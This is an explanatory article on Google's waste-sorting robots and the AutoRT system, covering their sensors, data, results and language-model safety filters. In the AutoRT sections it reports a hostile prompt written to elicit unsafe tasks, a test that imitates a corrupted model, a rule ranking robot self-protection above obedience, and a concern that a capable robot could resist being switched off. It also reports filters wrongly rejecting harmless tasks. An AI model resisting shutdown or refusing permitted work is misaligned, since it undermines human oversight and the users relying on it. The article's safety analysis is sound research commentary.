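The second protection is meant to keep the robot from hitting obstacles as it moves. Depth sensors measure the distance to nearby surfaces, and the software turns these measurements into a map of small cubes, each occupied or free. If the forearm would hit the station's frame halfway through a movement, the robot carries out the first half and stops. The check covers every part of the robot except the fingers, which have to touch objects to pick them up, so it does not prevent the fingers from touching a person's hand.

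The map's accuracy depends on the sensors. *Robo3R* (2026) describes a small test in which another robot used a depth camera to plan its movements. It avoided the obstacle in all five trials with ordinary objects, but in only two of five with transparent or reflective ones and two of five with thin ones. The sensors on Google's robots may have been better or worse, but glass and thin chair legs are common in offices. Sensors can also detect hazards that aren't there, which is safe but stops the work. When X took its robots to a second building in 2019, they would not move because light from the skylights made the sensors register holes in the floor, WIRED reported. If a person steps into the arm's path, the map has to change before the robot can react, and Herzog and colleagues do not state how often it was updated.

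The third protection stops all movement when the force at the wrist exceeds 7 newtons, roughly the weight of a 700-gram object. It works for things the fingers are allowed to touch and things the depth sensors missed, but only if the hand or gripper hits them. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) explains that a wrist sensor misses blows to the elbow or the base because a blow loads only the joints between the point of contact and the robot's base, and the wrist is on the other side of that point. Sensors in every joint can detect contact along the whole arm, but *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026) notes that manufacturers must build them into the motors from the start.

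According to *Physical AI* (2026), a wrist sensor measures the tool's weight and the forces from speeding it up or slowing it down along with the force of any contact, so software has to subtract the first two to find the third. Without a similar correction for the object in the gripper, lifting a full 700-millilitre bottle could exceed the threshold and stop the robot.

Nor does a limit of 7 newtons mean that the robot can never push harder than that. By the time the sensor reacts, the arm's speed and mass have largely determined the force of the blow. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, model such a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the soft tissue of the body. Their equations give a peak force of

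*F* = *v* × √(*k* × *m*)

where *v* is the arm's speed just before impact, *k* is the stiffness of the tissue, and *m* combines the moving mass of the arm with that of the body part. An arm moving twice as fast hits twice as hard. To limit the blow itself, engineers have to limit the speed beforehand, and Herzog and colleagues do not report how fast their arms moved. The force stop is more useful in the next moment, when the arm might otherwise keep pressing a trapped hand against the tray.

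All three protections depend on software and sensors, and the team also relied on people. In 2019 at least one employee walked beside each robot that left the practice area, ready to press a red stop button on its neck. Operators were still on site during the later deployments.

### Half a million labels

The robots recorded 9,527 hours of experience over 24 months. They made 540,000 attempts in the classrooms over about four months, and 32,500 in the offices. If the hours cover exactly these attempts, each one took about a minute on average, compared with 25 seconds in MT-Opt.

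Data collection was less automatic than in QT-Opt, where the arms labelled their own grasps. People looked at images from every classroom training episode and marked whether the robot had sorted an object, and the algorithm used their answer as the reward. Even at five seconds per episode, which is a guess, labelling 540,000 episodes would take 750 hours. People also refilled the trays and shuffled the objects, though nobody had to steer the robots.

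### What the practice bought

In the nine test scenes, the final policy sorted 84% of the misplaced objects. The success rate per attempt is a different figure, because the robot had up to 20 attempts per scene to sort between two and nine objects and could usually try again after a failure.

The team also tested versions with one or more parts missing, and a script that engineers had improved by hand.

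| Version | Misplaced objects sorted |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 84% |
| Improved script | 71% |
| No memory of earlier steps | 70% |
| No real practice, simulation only | 67% |
| No coloured dots | 59% |
| No real practice and a poor starting policy | 46% |

The percentages for the incomplete versions are consistent with a total of 92 misplaced objects for each version. With so few objects, the order of the middle rows could be due to chance, but the complete system's lead over them is probably real.

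Half a million real attempts raised the result from 67% to 84%, a modest gain for that much practice. The robots had already learned most of what they needed for these scenes in simulation. Even the simulation-only version used some real data, because the network that made its training pictures look realistic had learned from real camera images.

Removing the coloured dots hurt performance at least as much as removing all the real practice. Without them, the policy had to learn what each object was from rewards alone, and a reward of 0 could mean either that the robot gripped badly or that it chose the wrong tray. Labelled pictures are a much more direct way to teach that a yoghurt pot is recyclable.

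The comparison with the improved script matters most to a company choosing between programming its robots and having them learn through practice. Engineers kept working on the original script after the learning had begun, adding special methods for difficult objects, such as a different angle of approach for large lunch boxes. The improved script beat the simulation-only policy by a few points but ended 13 points behind the complete system. Herzog and colleagues admit they don't know which approach would perform better with more engineering or more data.

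Policies improved steadily as the share of real data used in training rose from none to a quarter, half and all of it, with no sign that more data had stopped helping. In the three scenes with unfamiliar objects, the biggest gain came from going from half the data to all of it.

### From 84% to 39%

The office results look much worse.

| Deployment | Days | Station visits | Reduction in contamination |
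|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 160 | 51 | 52% |
| November 2021 to April 2022 | 165 | 15 | 53% |
| May to August 2022 | 104 | 277 | 39% |

The change in lighting and flooring between the classroom and the office buildings evidently had little effect when the waste was the same. The team set up a classroom-style scene at one station in each building, and the robots succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 92.7% in the classroom. Both figures are above 84%, so this scene was probably easier than the average test scene.

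Part of the gap comes from the way the team measured success. For the classroom figure, the team counted objects, but for the office figure it compared the weight of misplaced waste before and after the robot's work. Suppose a tray contains a half-full bottle weighing 400 grams and eight 5-gram napkins, all misplaced. A robot that moves only the napkins has sorted 89% of the objects but only 9% of the weight. If it moves only the bottle, the figures are 11% and 91%. Converting one measure into the other requires knowing what was in the trays.

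Weight isn't obviously the better measure. Marshall and Bandhauer (2017), of the non-profit The Recycling Partnership, found that the most costly contaminants in household recycling were often very light. Loose plastic bags and tangled items such as hoses and clothes can stop a sorting plant, yet they made up only 13% of the contamination by weight. For an office, the useful measure depends on what the waste company charges for or rejects.

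In 2019 Brøndmo used yet another measure, reporting that the robots had cut contamination at X's offices from 20% to less than 5%, a reduction of more than 75%. Comparing this with the 2022 result doesn't show that the robots got worse, because Brøndmo doesn't explain whether the percentages refer to objects or weight, and the earlier robots sorted waste in the building where the team worked.

The fall from about 52% to 39% is easier to interpret, because all three deployments used the same measure. The first two took place when the pandemic had left the offices quiet. In November 2021 only a small percentage of Google's workforce was back on the Mountain View campus, according to WIRED's *Why is Alphabet spending millions for robots to perform chores* (2021). By the summer of 2022 the robots were finding overflowing trays, spilled liquids, rotten food and scraps of torn paper. Some items,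 such as keyboard packaging, were too big for the gripper. Others were packed too tightly for the fingers to get around them, and some people had balanced their waste in careful piles.

More people produce more kinds of waste, so a robot is more likely to encounter something it hasn't practised with. They also fill the trays, and even a familiar cup is hard to grip when other objects surround it. Measuring by weight may have made the effect larger, because the full weight of a heavy box counts against a robot that can't lift it.

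This explanation fits the classroom results, but the two quiet deployments include only 66 visits between them, so their figures could easily have been several points higher or lower. *Robotic deep RL at scale* (Levine and Herzog, 2023), Google's announcement of the work, summarizes all three deployments as a reduction of between 40% and 50%. That is a fair average, but it leaves out that the lowest result came from the busiest offices, which are the closest to ordinary working conditions.

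### 3,803 visits or 343

Herzog and colleagues write that the robots visited waste stations 3,803 times, but the visits in their table add up to only 343. They don't explain the difference.

The two totals probably count different things. In one passage, the 3,803 visits include every stage of the system's development over two years, so many would have involved earlier policies. The table covers three periods between August 2021 and August 2022, and may include only the visits for which the team worked out the weight of the misplaced waste. In another passage, however, the 3,803 visits come from a 14-month deployment, which is harder to square with this explanation.

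The larger figure of 3,803 visits fits the amount of data, since 32,500 attempts would average between eight and nine per visit. Over 343 visits the average would be about 95, far more than a few trays of waste would normally require. The contamination figures are therefore best read as results from about 9% of the visits, and nobody outside the project can tell whether those visits were typical.

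### Realistic data, slowly

The main limitation Herzog and colleagues name is that the system still depended heavily on the classrooms. They found the offices highly variable and a poor source of steady data, because people threw things away at different rates during the day and the week.

With a similar number of robots, the classrooms produced about 135,000 attempts a month and the offices about 2,300. Office attempts made up less than 6% of the total. They were valuable mainly because they showed the team which scenes to rebuild and which objects to label. The classroom robots then did the repeated practice.

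The pandemic caused some of the shortage, but there would have been one even in a full office. Once an office robot has sorted a station, it has to wait for people to missort more waste, whereas a classroom robot can start again as soon as someone shuffles the trays. Sending more robots to the same 30 stations would therefore have added very little data. The team would have needed more stations or more kinds of work for each robot.

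## AutoRT: language models choose the tasks

The waste-sorting robots could practise in an office only when somebody had put rubbish in the wrong tray. AutoRT's robots had more to do, because they drove around offices, kitchens and cafeterias while a language model proposed tasks with whatever objects they found there. Ahn and colleagues believe AutoRT was the first system in which robots controlled by a language model drove themselves around real buildings, set their own goals and acted on them.

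### One robot at one desk

To illustrate AutoRT's steps with an invented example, suppose a desk in one of the buildings holds a sponge, a paper cup, a packet of crisps, a stapler and a laptop.

The robot first has to find the desk. All the robots in a building share one map, which stores the position of each detected object and an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places things with related meanings close together. The software compares each object's embedding with the average embedding of about 70 familiar object names, such as "apple", "sponge" and "white mug". The best match scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The software then picks a destination at random, with a probability proportional to the score, so a desk that scores 0.8 is four times as likely to be picked as a coat stand that scores 0.2. The scores favour places where the tasks should be easy, and the random choice keeps the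 robots from visiting the same few spots.

Next, the software randomly chooses teleoperation, the scripted pick or RT-2 as the collection method. It does this before the language model proposes tasks, because the tasks have to suit the method. Suppose it chooses teleoperation.

A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, describes the desk and lists five objects on it. The language model receives this text in a prompt, along with a set of written rules (the *robot constitution*) and instructions for the chosen method. For teleoperation it has to propose ten tasks, none of them "boring pick and place". A second prompt then sets up the *affordance filter*, in which a language model assigns each task to a method that can do it or gives a reason to reject it. Half of the list might look like this:

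| Proposed task | Result of the filter |
|---|---|
| Wipe the desk with the sponge | Teleoperation |
| Balance the cup on the stapler | Teleoperation |
| Pick up the sponge | Scripted policy |
| Open the packet of crisps | Rejected, needs two arms |
| Close the laptop | Rejected, electrical object |

Since the draw selected teleoperation, the software chooses at random between the first two tasks. If it picks the wiping task, an operator takes control of the robot and uses it to wipe the desk while the computer records.

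With the script, the language model would have received only the list of objects and proposed three picks, such as "pick sponge". RT-2 allows a few more kinds of task, including moving one object near another, standing something upright and opening a drawer.

After each attempt, the software scores how different the recording is from earlier ones, and the cycle starts again. The robot can drive to a new scene instead of waiting for someone to tidy the last one, so AutoRT needed fewer manual resets than ordinary data collection.

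The language model works only from the vision-language model's description of the desk, so if that description mistakes the sponge for a sandwich, the language model will propose tasks involving a sandwich. Ahn and colleagues list invented objects and blurred images among the causes of such errors. They add that language models reason poorly about an object's physical properties and about what a particular robot can do. In *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024) describe a similar system whose model also proposed tasks the robot couldn't do. It might suggest opening a microwave that the arm could not reach, so they gave it a fixed list of tasks to choose from.

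### Whether the proposals made sense

Ahn and colleagues compared the language model with a simple program that paired a random verb with an object in view. They put a robot in front of five scenes and generated 75 unfiltered tasks with each method. In one version, a person also gave the language model a request, such as to collect gardening tasks.

| Task generator | Possible to do | Relevant to the request |
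|---|---|---|
| Random verb and object | 52% | 27% |
| Language model, no request | 83% | 28% |
| Language model with the request | 77% | 61% |

The random program produced tasks like "open keyboard". A language model rarely produces such tasks because it has learned from text how people use keyboards. The request more than doubled the share of relevant tasks, so a user could steer data collection with a sentence. Because the 75 tasks came from only five scenes, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 52% and 83% is large. "Possible" means only that a task made sense in the scene, and a robot could still fail at it.

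### One person for several robots

The chance of randomly selecting teleoperation depended mainly on how many robots each person supervised. With one person for three robots, Ahn and colleagues kept it below one in three. If each robot needed an operator a third of the time, one robot on average would need the operator at any moment. But if the robots acted independently, two or more would need the operator at once about 26% of the time, which is a good reason to stay below the limit.

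One person watched 3 to 5 of the robots that drove around. Other robots stayed in one place and skipped the driving step, and one person could watch up to eight of them because they moved within a smaller area. By the same reasoning, the limit on teleoperation would be one in five with five robots and one in eight with eight.

Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, one of the project's leaders, explained the reasoning behind this in The Cognitive Revolution's *Robotics Research Update, with Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind*. A laboratory with hundreds of robots can't also employ hundreds of operators, so the team estimated how much human attention it would have and used it for tasks that the robots' own policies could not do, or for correcting their mistakes. The team wanted each operator to record at least as many demonstrations as they would with a single robot, even if the other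 robots got help less often. In practice, the operators recorded slightly more.

### What the 77,000 episodes contain

AutoRT ran for seven months in four office buildings and collected about 77,000 episodes. Ahn and colleagues count 53 robots, while Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) gives 52. At most, a little over 20 worked at once. The robots could start in a new area within a day because the team only had to change the driving boundaries.

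The team partly staged the scenes, because a robot in an office sees mostly office supplies and the language model then proposes mostly office tasks. To get more variety, they gathered more than 100 objects, such as plastic toys and drink cans, and scattered a different selection each day. They also did some of the recording in rooms set up for the purpose.

| Method | Episodes | Success rate | Share of episodes | Share of successes |
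|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted policy | 73,293 | 21% | 95% | 86% |
| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% | 1% | 0.2% |

The shares of successes follow from multiplying each number of episodes by its success rate. Ahn and colleagues do not say who or what judged whether an attempt succeeded, and Zhou and colleagues point out that AutoRT had no automatic success detection.

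Teleoperation's 4% share is far below the limit of one in three or one in five. Ahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. The teleoperated tasks were more complicated and probably took longer, so their share of the robots' time may have been higher than 4%.

The robots were autonomous only in a limited sense. Nobody steered the arm in 96% of the episodes, but in nearly all of those the language model had chosen only which object the script should try to pick up. People operated the robots for most of the more inventive tasks. On the project's website, Ahn and colleagues illustrate the language model's creativity with four videos of robots arranging cups in a circle, fluffing pillows, counting objects and stacking boxes, all operated by a person. People also scattered the objects, watched the robots and sometimes reset the scenes.

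RT-2 was not ready to share the operators' work. According to *Physical AI*, it produces each movement as a short series of tokens, which specify how far the gripper should shift and turn, whether it should open or close, and whether the episode should end. It learned about objects partly from the internet, but it learned to move only from robot recordings. Gopalakrishnan said in the interview that RT-2 could apply familiar movements to new objects but could not generate new movements. Her colleague Ted Xiao said the older recordings included about 17 objects, far fewer than the robots encountered in the offices.

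### Two measures of variety

Ahn and colleagues judged AutoRT by the diversity of the data it collected. They reasoned that existing learning methods could not yet make good use of such data, so the performance of a robot trained on it would be a poor measure of the data's value.

One of their two scores measures how much the instructions differ. A language model converts each instruction into an embedding, scaled so that every embedding has a length of 1. If the embeddings of two instructions point in directions separated by an angle θ, the distance between them is

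*d* = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

Two identical instructions have a distance of 0. Two instructions whose embeddings are at a right angle have a distance of √2, or about 1.414, which Ahn and colleagues treat as the optimal average. The table converts their results into angles.

| Source of the instructions | Average distance | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| Language Table, an earlier dataset | 0.988 | 59° |
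| BC-Z, an earlier dataset | 1.070 | 65° |
| RT-1 | 1.073 | 65° |
| AutoRT with the vision-language model PaLI | 1.100 | 67° |
| AutoRT with the vision-language model FlexCap | 1.137 | 69° |

FlexCap did better than PaLI and gave more detailed descriptions, including details such as the colours of objects. Even so, AutoRT closed only about a fifth of the gap between RT-1 and the optimal score.

Different instructions don't necessarily require different movements. "Pick sponge" and "pick stapler" differ somewhat as sentences, but the script does almost the same thing for both. AutoRT's scores also come from tasks generated for 70 sampled scenes, so they measure what the language model proposed rather than the mix of episodes the robots recorded, which were overwhelmingly simple picks.

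The other score measures how unusual an episode looks. An image model turns the first and last pictures into an embedding, and the score is the distance from that embedding to the centre of the nearest of 1,000 existing clusters of recordings. Successful episodes from all three of AutoRT's methods scored higher than the RT-1 recordings, and those from teleoperation scored highest. Ahn and colleagues don't specify which recordings formed the clusters. If most were old ones, the RT-1 data would score low partly for that reason.

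The image model receives no pictures from the middle of an episode, so a smooth wipe and a clumsy one get the same score if they leave the desk looking the same. A different carpet can also make an old task look new. In a small trial, robots spoke their scores aloud and supervisors rearranged the scenes to raise them, leaving crooked tables, overturned recycling bins and objects on chairs. The trial did not test whether robots learn more from scenes like these.

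Neither score measures the variety of movement, which Ahn and colleagues expected to become the next bottleneck in robot learning. But their plots of the gripper's paths show that the operators' movements vary much more than the script's.

### What RT-1 learned from the data

To check whether the data were useful at all, the team retrained RT-1, which was quicker and cheaper to train than RT-2. Half of the training examples came from the original RT-1 recordings and half from AutoRT. The team tested the retrained model on two kinds of task that RT-1 had done badly. One was picking up objects at different heights, with four instructions each for a desk, a lower table and the floor. The other was wiping a table, with five instructions. The robot tried each instruction twice.

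| Version | Picking at different heights | Wiping |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 0 of 24 | 1 of 10 |
| Retrained on all AutoRT data | 3 of 24 | 3 of 10 |
| Retrained on AutoRT's teleoperated data only | 0 of 24 | 2 of 10 |

The numbers are too small to show that retraining helped. If it had made no difference, the fully retrained version would still have made all three successful picks about 12% of the time. In wiping, it would have led by three successes to one or better about 29% of the time.

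Later work on robot testing shows that these samples are much too small. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a success rate near 50% over ten trials has a margin of error of about plus or minus 30 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that reliably comparing two policies that differ by 20 points, as the two versions did at wiping, takes 57 matched pairs of trials. It also argues that the sample size in tests on unfamiliar objects should be the number of objects rather than the number of attempts. By that standard, the picking test has closer to 12 trials than 24.

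Ahn and colleagues take the result for the teleoperated data as a sign that the script's recordings were useful. This is plausible, since the script only picked things up, often in places where RT-1 had never practised. But the evidence is the same difference of three successes in 24. The test also did not include a version of RT-1 trained further on the old recordings alone, so any real improvement might have come partly from the longer training.

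Descriptions of this result vary in strength, and the cautious ones fit the numbers better. The abstract that Ahn and colleagues published in January 2024 says that the data improves robot policies, but the abstract of the full study does not. The full study calls the increases "modest" and the test a "sanity check", yet its conclusion credits the retrained model with "novel capabilities".

### Many tasks with few examples

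Ahn and colleagues explain the low success rates by saying that AutoRT was meant to collect diverse data, not to succeed often. Some evidence supports this priority. RT-1 lost much of its ability in new situations when the team removed just a quarter of its tasks, and *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) also found that the variety of tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations of each. But the same study found that some kinds of variety do harm. For example, a task can be harder to learn when operators work at different speeds.

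AutoRT's data is varied but contains few examples of each instruction. Its episodes cover 6,650 distinct instructions, with about 12 episodes per instruction on average and, at the overall success rate of 23%, fewer than three successes. RT-1's recordings included about 175 demonstrations per instruction. Many of AutoRT's instructions overlap, since "pick up the sponge" and "pick sponge" count separately, but the scenes and object positions also changed constantly. Ahn and colleagues say such sparse data is harder to learn from than the datasets behind RT-1 and RT-2.

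They expected better results from a system in which, unlike in AutoRT, collection and learning develop together.

Zhou and colleagues built a system of this kind with five small arms on tables. A vision-language model identifies which tasks on a fixed list are possible in the current scene, and the software picks the one the robot has tried least. Another model turns the instruction into a picture of the desired result, and the policy tries to make the scene match it. The vision-language model then judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the policy trains on the successes. During training, any later picture from a recording can serve as the goal, so the policy can learn from an attempt without a precise description. After 30,500 attempts, fewer than half as many as AutoRT's, the success rate had doubled across ten scenes. But the arms stayed on their tables, and barriers kept the objects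 from falling off.

In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), the software favours tasks the robot has recently done badly at. Practice raised the success rate on eight tasks from 55% to 71.9%. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the success rate of robots pushing blocks on a table rose from about 62% to 87% or more, with one person watching three or four stations. Both projects are evidence that a few people can supervise useful practice, but they covered a far narrower range of tasks than AutoRT attempted.

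There is also a strong case for recording more human demonstrations. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) trained policies on human demonstrations, let them practise, and added the successful attempts to the training data. The gain was usually around 10%. Adding a few more human demonstrations repeatedly helped more than adding ten times as much autonomous data. Giving extra weight to unusual episodes produced inconsistent results, which is a reason to doubt that a high novelty score means an episode is valuable. However, the researchers trained each policy from scratch on a single task, so their results may not apply to a model like RT-1 that has already learned hundreds of tasks.

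Mirchandani and colleagues were studying imitation, for which failed attempts are of little use, and more than three-quarters of AutoRT's episodes were failures. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses failures as well as successes to train a video model that predicts what will happen when the robot makes a given movement. A missed grasp helps train this model because it shows how an object slides or tips when the gripper hits it badly. To collect the recordings, a vision-language model proposes tasks and a learned policy attempts them, for up to eight hours without a person. The video model predicted missed grasps, slips and collisions more accurately after training on six hours of these recordings than after training on six hours of human demonstrations. Practising inside the video model improved a policy's success rate on the real robot by up to 65%.

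## AutoRT's safety rules and how well they worked

A language model that generates tasks for a robot can generate dangerous ones, such as handing someone scissors or moving a laptop next to the sink. AutoRT's team tried to prevent this by putting rules in the model's prompts. They also kept conventional safeguards on the robots and in the rooms in case the rules failed.

### The robot constitution

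Ahn and colleagues took the idea of a robot constitution from Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles and is then trained on the revised answers. They put AutoRT's rules only in the prompt, in a passage where a robot introduces itself as "ethical and law abiding", and did not train the model on them.

| Category | Rules |
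|---|---|
| Foundational | F1: do not injure a person. F2: protect the robot's own existence, unless this conflicts with F1. F3: obey people's orders, unless this conflicts with F1 or F2. |
| Safety | S1: no tasks involving people, animals or other living things. S2: no sharp objects. S3: no electrical objects. |
| Embodiment | E1: lift nothing heavier than a book. E2: no tasks that need two arms. |

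A fourth category holds the user's request, if there is one. The same rules appear in the prompt that generates tasks and in the prompt for the affordance filter.

The foundational rules are too general to settle most cases, since almost nobody would describe cutting paper as injuring a person. The safety rules settle such cases by excluding scissors altogether. The embodiment rules mostly prevent wasted attempts, because the language model's prompt has to specify that this robot has one arm.

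### Two changes to Asimov's laws

The foundational rules are a revised version of the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced in his 1942 story "Runaround". Asimov's first law forbids a robot to harm a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders, and the third requires it to protect itself. When the laws conflict, the earlier one takes precedence.

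AutoRT's team removed the inaction clause, explaining that the robot's agency is limited and that they did not want to bias it towards inaction. The first reason makes sense, because a one-armed robot that fails at most of its grasps could easily hurt someone by attempting a rescue. The second is hard to follow, since the clause forbids inaction. Perhaps they feared that a model looking for every possible harm would reject harmless tasks.

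A robot can often prevent harm without touching anyone. It could alert its supervisor if its camera shows water on a kitchen floor, for example, but none of AutoRT's rules require this. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents constitutions that a language model wrote from pictures, which include duties such as reporting hazards and seeking help when a situation becomes unsafe. A duty to warn would have avoided the risks of a clumsy rescue, but it would have made little difference in AutoRT because the constitution only affected which practice tasks the robots attempted.

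The team also ranked self-protection above obedience because people might request tasks that endanger the robots. In the team's view, robots at the time needed more protection from people than people needed from robots.

Asimov's own story shows a problem with this change. People on Mercury order a robot to fetch fuel they badly need from a place that is dangerous for the robot. It runs in circles because the order and the need to protect itself pull it in opposite directions. It stops circling only when a person deliberately walks into danger, because the first law then requires it to act. Under AutoRT's rules, the robot would have refused to fetch the fuel at all, and without the inaction clause it would have had no duty to save the person.

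In an office where the instructions involve sponges and cups, damage to the robot may well be the more realistic worry. But the new order of the rules would be a poor choice for a more capable robot, which might treat being told to switch off as a threat to its existence. AutoRT avoided this conflict because a person could stop the robot with a physical button, regardless of the language model's output.

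### What the filter caught and missed

To test the filter under ordinary conditions, the team labelled all 259 tasks that the language model had proposed in 64 scenes. They counted a task as suitable only if it was both safe and possible for the robot.

| | Filter accepted | Filter rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | 200 | 28 | 228 |
| Unsuitable tasks | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Total | 214 | 45 | 259 |

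The share of suitable tasks rose from 88% before filtering to 93% among the 214 tasks that the filter accepted. The filter therefore cut the share of unsuitable tasks by only about half, from 12% to 6.5%.

The filter caught 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks, a *recall* of 55%. With so few unsuitable tasks in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 73%. The filter also rejected 28 suitable tasks, so most of its rejections were mistakes. Ahn and colleagues would rather reject suitable tasks than accept unsuitable ones, which is reasonable when the model can easily propose more.

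Ahn and colleagues do not separate unsafe tasks from impossible ones, so some of the 14 misses may have been harmless tasks that needed a second arm.

All 14 were teleoperation tasks, and the human operators refused to do them. Ahn and colleagues attribute the misses to the demand for variety in these tasks, which were meant to be complex and creative. Such a task can go wrong because of the movement or the way two objects interact, even if each object is harmless. The script's tasks were all simple picks, so the filter had little to check besides the object.

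The filter's own prompt may have worsened its performance. It describes the script as able only to pick up objects, but describes teleoperation as asking a human for help, without stating any limits. Two of its worked examples assign teleoperation tasks that, read literally, break the safety rules: putting beans into a coffee grinder, which is an electrical object, and watering plants, which are living things. The prompt also includes the proposed tasks without the description of the scene, so a model given only "move the cup to the shelf" cannot tell whether the cup is full of hot coffee.

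Fortunately, the filter's misses occurred where a person checked every task before the robot started it. If a learned policy became good enough to take over these varied tasks, the filter would be weakest on tasks that no operator was there to refuse.

### Scenes chosen to be difficult

In a second test, the team set up five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. They generated tasks with three prompts. One contained the constitution, a neutral one had no rules, and a hostile one was written to produce unsafe tasks. They then passed each set of tasks through a filter that also contained the constitution.

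| Prompt for proposing tasks | Suitable before filtering | Suitable after the rule-based filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 13 of 49 (27%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Neutral | 9 of 50 (18%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| With the constitution | 35 of 50 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

Adding the rules to task generation raised the share of suitable tasks from 18% to 70%. Using them in both steps raised it to 83%.

The hostile prompt had the highest percentage, 87%, but it left the robot with only 13 suitable tasks, compared with 25 when both steps included rules. The filter had rejected 34 of the 49 hostile proposals. A filter can produce a clean list from very bad proposals by discarding most of them, but then the robot has little to practise.

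Asking the language model to check its own proposals was of little use without the constitution's rules. Across the three sets of proposals, the filter caught 18 of 92 unsuitable tasks without the rules and 79 with them. In one scene with scissors and a fire extinguisher, it rejected one of ten proposals without the rules and nine with them. The only proposal it allowed with the rules was to turn the extinguisher round to check its label.

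The published results contain a misprint. For the combination with rules in both steps, the study lists the filter's recall as 26/39, or 67%. However, 15 of the 50 proposals were unsuitable and 5 of those remained after filtering, so the filter caught 10 of 15, which is also 67%. The fraction 26/39 appears directly above as the share of suitable tasks for a different filter, and was probably copied into the wrong cell.

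The rule-based filter caught 86% of unsuitable tasks in the five difficult scenes, compared with 55% in the ordinary test. The difficult scenes were probably easier for the filter in one respect, because they contained exactly the things listed in the rules, while the problems in ordinary scenes were less obvious. Even so, one in six of the tasks that remained after both steps was unsuitable, and five scenes are too few to show how the rules would perform in a different building.

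### Safeguards that did not depend on the prompt

A language model may fail to follow its prompt, so Ahn and colleagues did not rely on the constitution, and they expected a small percentage of unsafe tasks to pass the filter. The rules also affect only which task is chosen. Picking up a sponge is allowed, but the moving arm can still hit someone who leans across the desk.

The team therefore used several other safeguards:

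- A robot paused if the force on its joints, rather than at the wrist as on the waste-sorting robots, exceeded a set limit. Ahn and colleagues do not report the limit they chose.
- People could disengage any robot at once with a physical emergency-stop button.
- At least one person had to supervise, with every robot in line of sight, unless a barricade closed off the robots' workspace.
- Staff removed objects that a robot could not handle safely, even though the prompts already told the model to avoid them.
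- Before recording a demonstration, the operator checked whether the proposed task was sensible.

Most of these measures are standard in robot laboratories. The line-of-sight rule limits how far a fleet can spread out, because one person can't watch robots in three different rooms. It also doesn't ensure that every robot is being watched, since an operator who is steering one robot's gripper towards a cup may have the others in view without paying attention to them.

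Google DeepMind still combines safeguards in this way. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, which together help prevent accidents. Adding slices helps only if their holes are in different places. AutoRT's two language-model steps had some of the same holes, because the first step based its tasks on a description of the scene that could be wrong, and the filter then judged those tasks. The force limit and the emergency stop did not depend on that description.

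### Testing whether models recognize danger

AutoRT's two tests covered only 69 scenes. In March 2025, Sermanet and colleagues published a much larger test called the ASIMOV benchmark. They criticized AutoRT's constitution for being written by hand, which they thought limited its use in rare, unforeseen situations.

To create rare situations without endangering anyone, the researchers started with ordinary pictures, many from robots' cameras. They used a model to suggest a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator to add it. The model then generated desirable and undesirable instructions for the scene, along with rules that would prevent the undesirable ones. Other questions came from American hospital injury records, ethical dilemmas and science fiction. People judged which instructions were undesirable, and the score is the percentage of cases in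 which a model's answer matched theirs.

The team tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with many different constitutions. In one version, they told the model to swap good and bad in its judgements but still obey any constitution in its prompt. This imitates a model that somebody has corrupted.

| Rules in the prompt | Ordinary test | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
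| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, revised ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two versions. In the ordinary test, the best generated constitution beat having no rules by only about 4 points, and Asimov's laws beat it by 1.5, which could be chance. A two-line constitution titled "Good Person", which a model had revised once, scored 88.8%, higher than the 128 rules. When a model already has sensible judgement, telling it to use that judgement may be enough. The long lists helped mainly when the team had reversed the model's values, because a specific rule leaves less room for interpretation.

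These gains are small next to AutoRT's, where rules raised the share of suitable tasks from 18% to 70%, but the two studies measured different things. ASIMOV's questions are mostly about common sense, and a model can answer them without help. AutoRT counted a task as unsuitable if it broke a limit of the particular robot being used, and the model could learn those limits only from its prompt.

Detailed rules also have drawbacks. The 128 revised rules run to about 300,000 characters, and processing them before every decision would slow a robot down. In a live demonstration, a model with a generated constitution rejected cutting a banana because bananas are fragile. Another generated rule would have kept robots from touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit such lists for each workplace and do not recommend any one constitution for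 all robots.

Other researchers have also used Asimov's laws as a framework for tests. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes one such test, AgentSafe, a simulated environment with 1,350 hazardous tasks that endanger people, the surroundings or the robot itself. AgentSafe scores perception, planning and execution separately. Separate scores for AutoRT could have shown whether an unsuitable task came from a misread scene or from poor judgement about a scene that the model had described correctly.

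### Weight limits and moving pictures

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind trained its robot-reasoning model on ASIMOV's questions. The trained model scored about the same as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the extra training brought no clear advantage on these questions. Both models did well, which meant the benchmark was becoming too easy.

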